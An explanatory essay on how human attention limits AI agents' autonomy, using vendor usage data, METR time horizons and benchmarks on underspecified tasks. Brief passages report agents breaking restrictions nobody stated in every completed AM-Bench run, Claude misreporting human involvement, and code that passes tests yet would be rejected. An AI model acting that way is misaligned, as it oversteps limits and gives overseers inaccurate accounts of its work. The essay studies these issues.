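# Human attention as the limit on AI agents' autonomy in underspecified tasks

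## What does it mean for human attention to limit an agent's autonomy?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal. The software developer Willison (2025) explains this definition in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*. The tools are actions such as running code, querying a database or sending a message. The model requests an action, the software around it (the "harness") carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose its next step. The loop ends when it meets a stopping condition. A shop manager who types "build a daily sales report" can expect an agent to find the order database, write a program that adds up the sales, run it, fix whatever breaks and save the result.

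Human attention limits an agent's autonomy when the agent's work stops or goes wrong because it needs something only a person can supply, and that person is busy or away. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives a small example, in which an agent building a daily sales report pauses to ask which time zone defines a business day. Suppose the shop sells in both Los Angeles and London. When a customer in Los Angeles places an order at 11 p.m. on Monday, it is already 7 a.m. on Tuesday in London, and the manager's instruction does not settle which day's total should include the order. The manager could answer in seconds, but the agent has to wait until the manager sees the question.

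### Turns, autonomy and working while the person is away

Autonomy is how far an agent works without human direction or approval. Anthropic treats it as a property of a deployment, which depends on the model, how the user supervises it and how the product is designed. The same model has much more autonomy when the user has switched approvals off than when the user must approve every command. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models as agents, measures how long each turn lasts. A turn begins when the agent starts work after a human input and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds.

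In a chat, the person is already at the screen, so answering a question from the AI takes almost no effort. Work with agents is often asynchronous, meaning the person hands over a task, leaves, and comes back later. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's agent tool. Each agent has its own thread, so a user can start several tasks, let them run, and step in where one needs clarification, review or correction.

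*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long tasks with details removed, lists three drawbacks of asking the person a question: the person has to stop other work and later work out where they left off, the agent's work may stop until the reply comes, and too many questions reduce the person's confidence in the agent. The wait can be much longer than the time needed to answer. If the manager starts the report at 6 p.m. and leaves, and the time-zone question comes up at 6:10, a reply at 9 the next morning has taken 14 hours and 50 minutes. In Wang and colleagues' mathematical model, the person is available in any given period with probability $a$, so an answer takes $1/a$ periods on average, or four periods for someone who is available a quarter of the time. The agent can use some of the wait for work that does not depend on the answer, such as connecting to the database or laying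 out the charts. Once that work is done, it has to wait, keep searching or guess.

### Four points at which the report needs a person

The manager first has to set the goal. Besides typing the request, someone must decide that the shop needs a sales report and what the report is for.

The user may then have to answer questions during the work, such as which time zone to use or whether "sales" includes orders that customers have placed but not yet paid for. In Anthropic's sample of reasons why Claude Code stopped, the most common was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Another was to clarify a vague request.

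Approvals are a different demand on the same person. The agent may know exactly what to do and still need permission, for instance to read customer records or to email the finished report to the whole company. Some approvals are needed because the action is dangerous, and others because of a product's settings. At the time of Anthropic's study, for example, Claude Code required users to approve each action by default. An organisation can remove approvals of the second kind by changing the setting, but it loses whatever protection the setting gave.

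Finally, somebody has to check the result. A report can look finished and have plausible totals but still count late orders from Los Angeles on the wrong day. Checking also takes more of the manager's attention when the agent did not ask a question it should have asked.

### When an instruction leaves too much out

A task is underspecified when its instructions leave out something that determines whether the result is what the person wanted. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) applies the term when the request and the available context together do not determine the intended actions. A request as short as "Build a daily sales report" is therefore complete if the agent can read a company style guide that fixes the time zone, the currency and the treatment of refunds, but underspecified if the company has no such guide.

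Every instruction also omits things that do not matter, and it is hard to tell from the wording which omissions are harmless. Pu and colleagues tested this by removing details from 13 office tasks to make 233 versions, then running agents on each version several times. On 146 versions the agents failed every time, on 54 the outcome varied from run to run, and on 15 the agents reliably worked out what was missing. Those proportions are a poor guide to ordinary instructions, because the method favoured removing details that looked important and hard to guess. In the remaining 18 versions, the shortened instruction described a different but sensible task, and the agents did that task instead. If the manager forgets to write "leave out test orders", the request still reads as complete, and nothing in it would prompt a question.

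Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with unstated restrictions in *AM-Bench*. They ran 20 combinations of model and harness on 48 tasks, with full instructions and with various parts vague or missing. When the instructions omitted the restrictions, agents completed 77.5% of runs, about the same as the 77.0% with full instructions, but every completed run broke a restriction. The test is harsh because it holds agents to rules that nobody told them, but it shows that an agent can finish a task without meeting anything that looks like a gap in its instructions. Counting an agent's questions will therefore understate how much it needed from the person.

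### What only the person knows, what is on record, and what nobody has decided

Some missing details are known to the manager but not written down anywhere. For example, everyone in the office may know that the finance team closes its books on London time. The agent can't find this by searching, so it must ask or guess.

Other details are on record somewhere the agent can look. Last quarter's report may name the time zone, or the accounting software may have it in a settings file. An agent that looks there first spares the manager a question. The difficulty is that the agent often cannot tell beforehand whether a record exists. Wang and colleagues describe how its estimate should change as it searches. Let $p$ be the initial probability that the answer is on record, and $\alpha$ the probability that a single search finds it if it is. After $k$ failed searches, the probability that the answer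 is on record has fallen to

$$\frac{p(1-\alpha)^k}{1-p+p(1-\alpha)^k}.$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the probability that the agent can find the answer without the manager drops from 60% to 43% after one failed attempt and to 27% after two. The formula assumes that whatever the agent finds is correct, but an old settings file may well be wrong.

Some details are also still undecided. Suppose the manager opens the first draft and sees that Tuesday's sales are below zero because a large customer returned last week's order that day. The manager realises only then that a refund should count against the day of the original sale. If the agent had asked the evening before how to treat refunds, the manager might have had no view, or might have given an answer and then changed it after seeing the draft.

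Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, put this into a simple formal model. At any moment $t$ the person has a set of requirements, $I_t$, that they are able to state. There is a further set, $\mathcal{R}(I_t)$, of more specific wishes that they have not formed yet but would recognise if they met them. The person can only ask for what is in $I_t$. A wish moves across when the agent's reply names it or shows it in a draft:

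$$I_{t+1} = I_t \cup \{\text{wishes in } \mathcal{R}(I_t) \text{ that the reply names or shows}\}.$$

In their example, a user wants a personal essay with a "unique tone" but, when asked, doesn't know which tone. One draft is too emotional and the next is too distant. By comparing them, the user works out that they want an essay that reveals a lot but stays composed.

On this account, no first instruction can specify the whole task, however long it is, because the manager can write down only the requirements that exist at the start, $I_0$. A longer brief can include more of these, such as the time zone, but it can't include the rule about refunds, because the manager forms that rule only when looking at a draft. The manager could pick a refund rule in advance, but it would be a guess about their own later opinion, and somebody would still have to look at the draft to see if the guess was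 right.

It is less certain how often people are in this position. Kim and colleagues tested models on simulated users. Instructions to help users discover what they wanted made one model worse on a drawing task, where the share of wishes uncovered fell from 45.6% to 40.0%, because the model mostly asked questions the simulated users could not answer. A second model, which offered concrete options instead, improved on a writing task. But the researchers had built the simulated users to be unable to answer such questions, so the results depend on that assumption and don't show how often it holds for real people. Evidence from real people is thinner but points the same way. In a study with 75 crowdworkers, a model trained by this method left people more satisfied and took less of their time. *Conversations in Space* (2026) reviews earlier research in which users formed and refined their goals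 while working with a model. Anthropic lists a change of requirements in the middle of a task among the reasons people interrupted Claude Code.

People probably leave more undecided when they ask for an essay or a drawing than when they ask for a sales report, and a manager who has read ten sales reports may already know everything they want in the next one. For a first report, a rough draft after ten minutes is likely to save more of the manager's time than another page of instructions.

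### Many agents, one person's judgement

The manager can start a second agent as easily as the first. In the example from Wang and colleagues, a second agent is building the shop's checkout and asks whether customers may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Although agents can run in parallel, both have now paused for the same person, who can think about only one question at a time. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) therefore treats oversight as an allocation problem, in which the supervisor must choose which agents to scrutinize.

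The underlying idea is more than fifty years old. The economist Herbert Simon wrote that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" in "Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World", an essay that Conversable Economist (2015) traces to a 1971 volume on computers and the public interest. Information uses up the attention of whoever receives it, so Simon held that most of the burden falls on the recipient. Caulfield (2018), in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*, reproduces Simon's story of a foreign ministry whose teletypes fell behind during busy periods in world affairs. The ministry bought much faster printers, but apparently nobody asked whether the officials, including the minister, could read the extra dispatches. Adding agents can likewise produce more output than people can read. Unlike a printer, however, an agent can also do some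 of the reading, by testing its own work and passing on only what needs a decision. Simon emphasized that kind of filtering in his talk.

The software engineer Osmani (2026), in *The Orchestration Tax is You*, applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about the gain from doing work in parallel. If a fraction $s$ of a job must happen in sequence and $N$ workers share the rest, the job goes faster by a factor of

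$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/N}.$$

Suppose each report takes an hour, including ten minutes of the manager's own judgement, so that $s$ is one sixth. Six agents then finish a batch of reports 3.3 times as fast as one agent, and twenty agents 4.8 times as fast. The speedup stays below six however many agents there are. If the manager checks some reports while agents build others, fewer agents are needed to come close to that limit, but the limit doesn't change. The number of agents one person can keep usefully busy is known as "fan-out". Osmani writes from experience and offers no measurements, and the real fraction surely varies from task to task, but the same arithmetic applies to any fraction.

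Human attention is the bottleneck when more agents, or more computing power for the same agents, would no longer add useful output, but another hour of the person's time would. A manager can be busy without being the bottleneck. If the manager often waits for the agents to finish, faster agents would help. The agents may also fail at the work. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, which limited each run to five minutes, 23% of runs remained incomplete even though the instructions left nothing out, and it isn't clear that better answers from a person would have helped. The delay may also come from other people later in the process. Johnston and colleagues cite research in which large gains on single tasks carried over only partly to final output because later human steps held it back.

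This test needs the word "useful" because agents can guess instead of waiting for a busy manager. An agent that assumes London time never pauses to ask, and twenty such agents will produce twenty reports by morning. The manager may then only skim them, much as Osmani describes developers accepting an agent's code because they no longer have the attention to form their own opinion. In that case, the shortage of attention leads to errors in approved reports instead of slowing the agents down.

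## How much human input do agents take in real use?

Companies that sell agents can observe how long the agents wait for people, because their logs record when an agent stops and when the user next types. Unchecked work is harder to observe, since an approval looks the same in a log whether or not the user read anything first. Most of the field data comes from two of these companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, and covers late 2025 to summer 2026.

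### Most turns are short, and the longest have grown

The median turn in Anthropic's Claude Code data was 45 seconds, and it stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also stable. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

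The length of a turn is only a rough guide to how much the agent needed its user. An agent can stop after 40 seconds because it has finished a one-line fix. Faster models and subagents (extra agents that work on parts of the task at the same time) shorten turns, while harder requests lengthen them. The user population also changes. It doubled between January and mid-February 2026, while the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests that the new users brought different work, and that people returning from the holidays swapped hobby projects for more narrowly defined tasks.

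The rise up to January was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers from this that existing models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them. It also cites time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate. That length is the time a skilled person would need, not the time the agent runs. The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't explain what held users back. They may have lacked time to supervise, not trusted the agent, or had few long tasks to give it.

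### Why agents stop and why people step in

To study the reasons, Anthropic had Claude analyse 500,000 interruptions by users and 500,000 completed turns, and then group similar cases. The most common groups were these:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
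| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Vague requests and choices between approaches make up 48% of the stops, but the share that involves an underspecified task is probably lower, because an agent could settle some technical choices without the user. Another 23% concern access and approval, which a company can partly settle in advance. The percentages also count every stop equally, so a missing password that holds up a whole evening's work counts the same as a question the user answers at once.

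The interruptions show that agents needed input they hadn't asked for. Almost a third of the interruptions supplied technical context or a correction, so the user had noticed a problem before the agent asked about it, if it would have asked at all. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow or stuck, and in many of those cases the user was waiting for the agent rather than the other way around.

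On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect how often it asks.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the proportion of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to around 9%. Anthropic attributes both increases to a change in how people supervise. Beginners who approve each command have little reason to interrupt, because they can refuse the next step. Experienced users let the agent run, watch it, and step in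 when something looks wrong.

There are other possible explanations. Part of the change may come from people finding the setting that turns approvals off. Some experienced users may have turned them off because of approval fatigue, the decline in real scrutiny when a person has to approve many actions. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Their 9% interruption rate shows that they were paying some attention, but not how closely they watched the other 91% of turns.

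Inside Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Over the same months, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, with Claude judging both difficulty and success. Whether each person intervened less in total depends on how many sessions they ran. An engineer who ran 64% more sessions would have intervened about as often as before.

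For agents that other companies build on Claude, Anthropic can see single tool calls but can't link them into sessions. In a sample of nearly a million calls, 73% appeared to come from agents with a person involved in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for the most complex, such as writing a compiler. A task with hundreds of steps is harder to approve step by step, which probably explains some of the gap. Manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the percentages are likely too high. But a customer's staff may also review the finished work later, which Anthropic can't see.

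Anthropic also cites *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan et al., 2025), a survey of practitioners. It found that the agents companies deploy tend to be simple and to work under human supervision. A company that builds an agent this way has decided in advance where people will step in, so frequent human input may reflect the design rather than the agent's failure to manage alone.

### Waiting, reading and managing at Anthropic

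*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) examines how agents affect a person's working week, which product logs can't show, at a company that has rebuilt much of its work around agents. According to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news account of the study, it draws on employment records, logs of AI use, measures of output, staff surveys, internal messages, calendars, hiring scorecards and 17 long interviews. In March 2026, agents at the company worked more total hours than employees for the first time. By August, interactive agents, which employees direct, worked six hours for every employee hour. Agents that run entirely on their own would add to that.

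Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for human input. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that faster work by agents "makes human attention the bottleneck for agent output".

*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) also gives estimates, by department, of how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote in a week. The estimates assume 0.75 words per token (the unit in which models produce text) and a reading speed of 250 words a minute. The reading would take 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal, policy and trust, and 43 in finance and accounting. In engineering and research it would take 424 hours (about 6.4 million words), which is more than the 168 hours in a week.

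Employees don't need to read all of this output. Much of what a coding agent generates is commands, drafts and code that it later replaces, and a test can check a program without anyone reading the code. The estimate is best understood as a measure of how much employees must leave unread. In engineering, that is nearly everything, so engineers have to rely on tests, summaries and other agents to choose what they look at. A marketing employee could still read everything, but it would take 30% of a 40-hour week.

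Some of the effort has gone into instructing agents, monitoring them and checking their output, which Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work". It rose from 10% of employees' interactive Claude sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Hochstein reports that infrastructure teams had the highest share, at 29%. His examples from the study include an agent that sorts other agents' requests, performance reviews for agents, and one agent reviewing another's output. These are shares of sessions, so they don't establish that employees spent 22% of their day on meta-work. A single session might produce a dashboard that saves its owner hours of checking.

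One engineer in the study complained that agents ask for help opening a juice box as urgently as they ask for help with a bleeding finger, which helps explain why people build such tools. Hochstein connects this to an older finding from automation research that a machine can't judge when to interrupt someone unless it has some model of what that person is doing. An employee with twenty waiting agents has to open each request to find out whether it matters, and that takes attention even when the answer is trivial.

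### How much of the waiting reflects a shortage of attention?

The 80% figure is easy to overinterpret because elapsed time includes nights, meetings and lunch unless the calculation leaves out long gaps. If the shop manager starts the sales report at 4 p.m., the agent finishes a draft at 6 p.m., and the manager looks at it at 9 the next morning, the agent has waited for 15 of the session's 17 hours, or 88%. The manager wasn't short of attention during that wait; they had gone home and might have been content to see the draft at noon.

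A rough calculation suggests that such gaps matter at Anthropic. Suppose that the six agent hours per employee hour count only time spent working, and that working time is a fifth of all session time. Each employee hour then corresponds to 30 hours of open sessions. An eight-hour day would have 240 session hours, which could mean 30 sessions open at once during office hours or ten open around the clock. The second seems more likely for an average employee, and much of the waiting would then happen outside working hours. If the six hours already include waiting, the agents worked for only about 1.2 hours per employee hour. Both calculations assume that the two figures cover the same sessions.

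An idle agent also costs a company little, because it uses almost no computing power while it waits for an answer, whereas a person is paid for an afternoon spent waiting. Hochstein points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Delay can still do harm, depending on the task. A fix for a failing website loses value by the minute, but a draft for next month's meeting can wait overnight without losing any. An average over all sessions combines urgent tasks with ones that can wait.

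The idle share can also rise without any loss of output. If six agents already take up all of a manager's attention, starting 24 more will add a lot of waiting and no finished work. The manager may still start them, because an extra session costs little and might turn up something useful. Attention is the limit with 30 agents, but it was also the limit with six, when the idle share was much lower. A high idle share can therefore occur whether attention is severely short or not short at all.

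The increase in meetings at Anthropic is another reason for caution. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, and even technical staff without managerial duties spent 16% more. The company's growth explains some of the increase, but if managers had thought that idle agents were the company's most expensive problem, they would probably have tried to cut meetings.

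Better evidence would compare the effect of more attention with the effect of more agents. Anthropic has calendars as well as agent logs, so its researchers could check whether engineers get less work accepted in weeks with more unexpected meetings. It would be more convincing to run an experiment that frees one randomly chosen group of employees from some meetings and gives another group faster models or more agents. If accepted work rose in the first group and stayed flat in the second, attention would be the binding limit. The researchers would have to count only work that passed a serious check, since a rushed employee can approve more work by reading less of it. Even without an experiment, they could separate the time an agent waited because its user was answering another agent from the time it waited because the user was asleep.

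The existing data offer some support for the claim. People probably wouldn't build agents to sort other agents' requests if they had attention to spare. Nights and lunch breaks might explain the idle time, but they are a weaker explanation for the growth of meta-work. But if attention is a limit, that limit has not been fixed. Engineers' code commits (saved changes to a software project) rose about fivefold in six months, which is more than longer working hours could explain.

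Part of that rise may have causes other than agents, so Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who had adopted coding agents with 74 who had not yet adopted them. They found that commits increased quickly after adoption. However, the engineers were not randomly assigned, and those who expected to gain most may have adopted first. The researchers also compared agent-written and handwritten code from the same employee, month and part of the codebase, and found no significant difference in how much was deleted or reversed within 90 days. This is somewhat reassuring about unread code, but the comparison would miss flaws that nobody notices in that time.

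### Use of agents beyond one company

OpenAI's data on Codex come from a different product and include many outside users. Johnston and colleagues found that in the week before June 11, 2026, 67.4% of users on business plans and 63.9% of those on personal plans never had two agents working at once. Most of those who did never ran more than two. Among OpenAI's own staff, only 10.7% kept to one agent at a time, and 28.6% had five or more running together at some point in the week.

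Most outside users, then, did not yet routinely have several agents competing for their attention. The count doesn't show whether they run a single agent because supervising a second would be too much, because they have only one suitable task, or because they don't know they can start another.

OpenAI's staff offer a slightly better test, because the company doesn't limit how much AI they use, so the cost of computing should hold them back very little. The median employee had agents running for a total of only 2.5 hours on June 11, while employees at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours a day, equal to three agents working around the clock. Limited attention may explain why the typical employee used agents so much less, although a lawyer and a researcher also differ in how much work they have that an agent can do. This spread is a reason to be careful with company-wide ratios such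 as Anthropic's six to one, because a few heavy users can raise them a great deal.

These running times give little information about waiting. Johnston and colleagues removed gaps of more than 30 minutes between responses, because agents in those gaps are often waiting for a user. Their figure therefore measures work done better than total session length does, but comparing Codex with Anthropic's 80% would require the long waits they removed.

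Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of sampled individual users who made at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. A model estimated these times from the wording of requests, for a small sample of accounts that had agreed to share data for training. People still gave further instructions as tasks grew. The first request in a thread was more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve over an hour of human work, which fits a pattern in which users hand over the main job first and then refine the result. Johnston and colleagues also cite SWE-chat, a dataset of real sessions with open-source developers, in which users had to correct coding agents substantially.

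Users can supply some of this input once and reuse it. Codex lets them save instructions for a recurring task as a "skill", for example a team's rules for drawing charts. The share of weekly users who used at least one skill rose from 5.4% at the start of March 2026 to 26.6% in mid-June, and within OpenAI it was 96.2%. Some skills come with the product and contain nothing specific to the user, but custom ones were among the fastest growing. If the shop manager saved a skill that specified the time zone and how to treat refunds, the agent wouldn't need to ask about either for next month's report.

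People still spend a lot of time with these tools. In a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic puts average use at 20 hours a week, though users presumably do other things for some of that time while the agent runs.

Interviews cover parts of a business that logs don't. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. The companies described few layoffs but less hiring, and said that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it. This fits the idea that human work around the agents limits what companies gain from them, but it is weak evidence about attention in particular, because a company may need to reorganise for many other reasons, such as scattered data or unclear responsibilities. Interviews with existing customers also leave out companies that tried the product and gave up.

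Nearly all of these numbers come from companies that sell agents, and they often rely on the companies' own models to judge how hard a task was or why someone interrupted. The vendors have the best access to the data, but they gain if customers believe agents could do more with less supervision. The data are also weighted toward software, which accounts for nearly half of the tool calls that Anthropic sampled from other companies' agents and for the largest share of Codex use. A developer can run a program to see if it works, whereas checking a legal opinion or a diagnosis may take the same expertise as producing it. An hour of agent work in those fields could therefore need considerably more human attention than an hour of coding.

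## How far do the gains in agent autonomy depend on well-specified tasks?

The best-known measure of how much agents can do alone is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR calculates it from tasks whose instructions contain everything the agent needs, and agents have improved very quickly on such tasks. An agent that gets better at them will not necessarily get better at handling requests that leave out needed information, such as a shop manager's one-line request for a sales report.

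### What a time horizon measures

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, on which METR predicts that it will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time. For a task of length $t$ and a model with a 50% horizon of $h$, the curve has the form

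$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure and found that 80% horizons were about five times shorter than 50% horizons. If that ratio still holds, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has an 80% horizon of eight hours. Extending the same curve puts its 99% horizon at roughly 12 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them. But a manager who plans to use reports without checking them needs a reliability nearer to 99% than to 50%.

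Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR designs them to be "self-contained and well-specified", with success criteria that a program can check, and generally gives the human testers the same instructions as the agents. This makes the comparison fair, but it means the humans don't benefit from knowing the workplace. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or a freelance contractor could do in two hours, and notes that most real work draws on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge. A contractor would have to ask whether the finance team uses London time, which the manager's own bookkeeper might already know.

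Kwa and colleagues also rated their tasks on 16 features that make work "messier". Models did much worse on the messier tasks, but improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy ones. The features included limited resources, an environment that changes during the task, and instructions that omit how the work will be scored. Of these three, only the last concerns what the instructions leave out. An agent can therefore fail a messy task because the task is difficult, because its instructions are incomplete, or both, and the overall messiness score doesn't separate the two.

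### The newest figures, and how exact they are

METR's original paper estimated that the length of task the best models can complete doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from about 165 days to 131. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks in November. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

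The trend is better established than any single horizon. METR had few very long tasks before the update, and it had only estimated the human time for many of them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis to include the uncertainty in human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 if the human times had a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people.

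Increasing the time horizon by the same factor also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, so extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours.

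METR's update also included work that a program can't easily score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These failures of judgement may not come from missing instructions. A model might be unable to design a useful evaluation even if METR described in detail what makes one useful.

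The largest estimate of the gap between test tasks and real work comes from writer Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which compares METR-style horizons at 80% success with data on how models perform on research work inside OpenAI and Google. The METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as those based on OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those based on Google's. Naam extrapolated the METR-style horizons from the models' scores on a general capability index, so they are not METR's own measurements. Critics have also objected that some of the companies' real tasks may be impossible for anyone. Even if the ratios are right, they combine the effects of harder problems, missing context and stricter standards, so they can't be used to estimate the effect of vague instructions alone.

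### Code that passes the tests but isn't accepted

Software projects can check the same piece of code with automatic tests and with a review by maintainers, the people who decide which changes to include. Comparing the results is one way to study standards that nobody wrote into the task. METR notes that agents' performance drops substantially when a person judges the work as a whole.

In one such comparison, from August 2025, METR gave an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' tests about 38% of the time, but none of the passing code that METR reviewed could be merged into the project without further changes. The usual problems were too few new tests, missing documentation, formatting errors and poor code quality. For METR's later *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers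 from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests.

Some of these failures come from requirements that the task description left out. A bug report seldom mentions how the project formats its code or how many tests each change needs. An agent can often find those rules in the project's contributor guide or infer them from the existing code, without asking the maintainer. Other rejected changes didn't properly fix the problem or broke something else. The tests missed these mistakes, and a longer bug report might not have prevented them.

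The agents in both comparisons are now old, and this gap has probably narrowed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay on how the company uses AI to develop AI, says that many of the company's staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 but about equal by spring 2026. If they are right, agents have become better at meeting standards that are written down or common among programmers.

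### Ten thousand agents and one exact question

The Navier–Stokes problem shows what agents can do when the goal is fully specified. This Millennium Prize problem in mathematics is to determine whether the equations that describe fluid flow can break down when the flow starts out smooth. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution that about 10,000 agents had found in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *“Why would you ruin your career?”* (2026). The proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

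The prize rules define exactly what counts as a solution, and software can check every step of a proof, so no agent had to ask anyone what the result should look like. If all 10,000 agents ran for the whole 88 hours, they did 880,000 hours of work, or about a century. If each had asked one question that took a minute to answer, one person would have needed 167 hours to answer them all, almost twice as long as the run. People still had to confirm that the statement in the proof-checking software matched the prize problem, but only once.

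The agents may have started with more than the problem statement. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Even if Buckmaster is right, people contributed one important idea about the method to the whole effort, rather than answering thousands of agents separately.

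### Freelance briefs

Few clients can define what they want as exactly as a mathematician can. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests agents on projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, such as design, video and data work. The agent receives the client's brief and any files the freelancer had to work from. Human evaluators then judge whether a reasonable client would find the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

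When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent reached that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% at a high effort setting by November 2026. This is strong evidence that recent gains extend beyond work that a program can score. A brief for an animated advertisement doesn't state every quality that separates a professional result from an amateur one, so an agent has to know many of them already.

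The index is weaker evidence of whether agents can meet one client's particular wishes. Clients write freelance briefs for strangers, so the briefs usually contain more than a manager would tell a colleague. The evaluators judge the work as a reasonable client would, rather than as the original client, who might have rejected a competent logo because it resembled a competitor's. The index also excludes work that requires interacting with the client, such as tutoring.

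GPT-6 Astra scored about 21% on the same index in Anthropic's results, although it can finish some week-long tasks in METR's tests. Unstated standards may explain part of the difference, but many freelance projects also require visual skills that METR's software tasks don't test.

### What happens when a research question gets vaguer

Pu and colleagues isolated the effect of missing information by removing details from complete requests for office tasks. In October 2026, Wen, Dong and colleagues used the same approach in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* to study deep research agents, which search for sources and write long reports with citations.

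Wen and colleagues began with real questions, so that the details they removed would resemble the ones people actually forget. For two weeks, three junior researchers used such an agent in their own work, rewording each question until they were satisfied with the answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final version added information missing from the first. The researchers added limits on the scope, such as a period or place, in 45% of those cases, precise technical terms in 37%, and preferences about the answer in 33%. Wen and colleagues then used a model to remove the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing benchmarks, producing 1,922 vaguer versions.

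One question was about using an inhaled drug, tranexamic acid, to treat bleeding after a tonsil operation. When the rewritten question left out the operation, the agent wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. A separate AI model scored every report against the original question, so an accurate, well-argued report could still lose marks for answering a question the user hadn't meant to ask.

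The table gives the results on one of the benchmarks, ResearchQA, for questions that had lost every removable detail.

| Agent | Score, complete question | Score, vaguest version | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Noticed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 0.61 | 0.22 | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| Tongyi-DR | 0.84 | 0.33 | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

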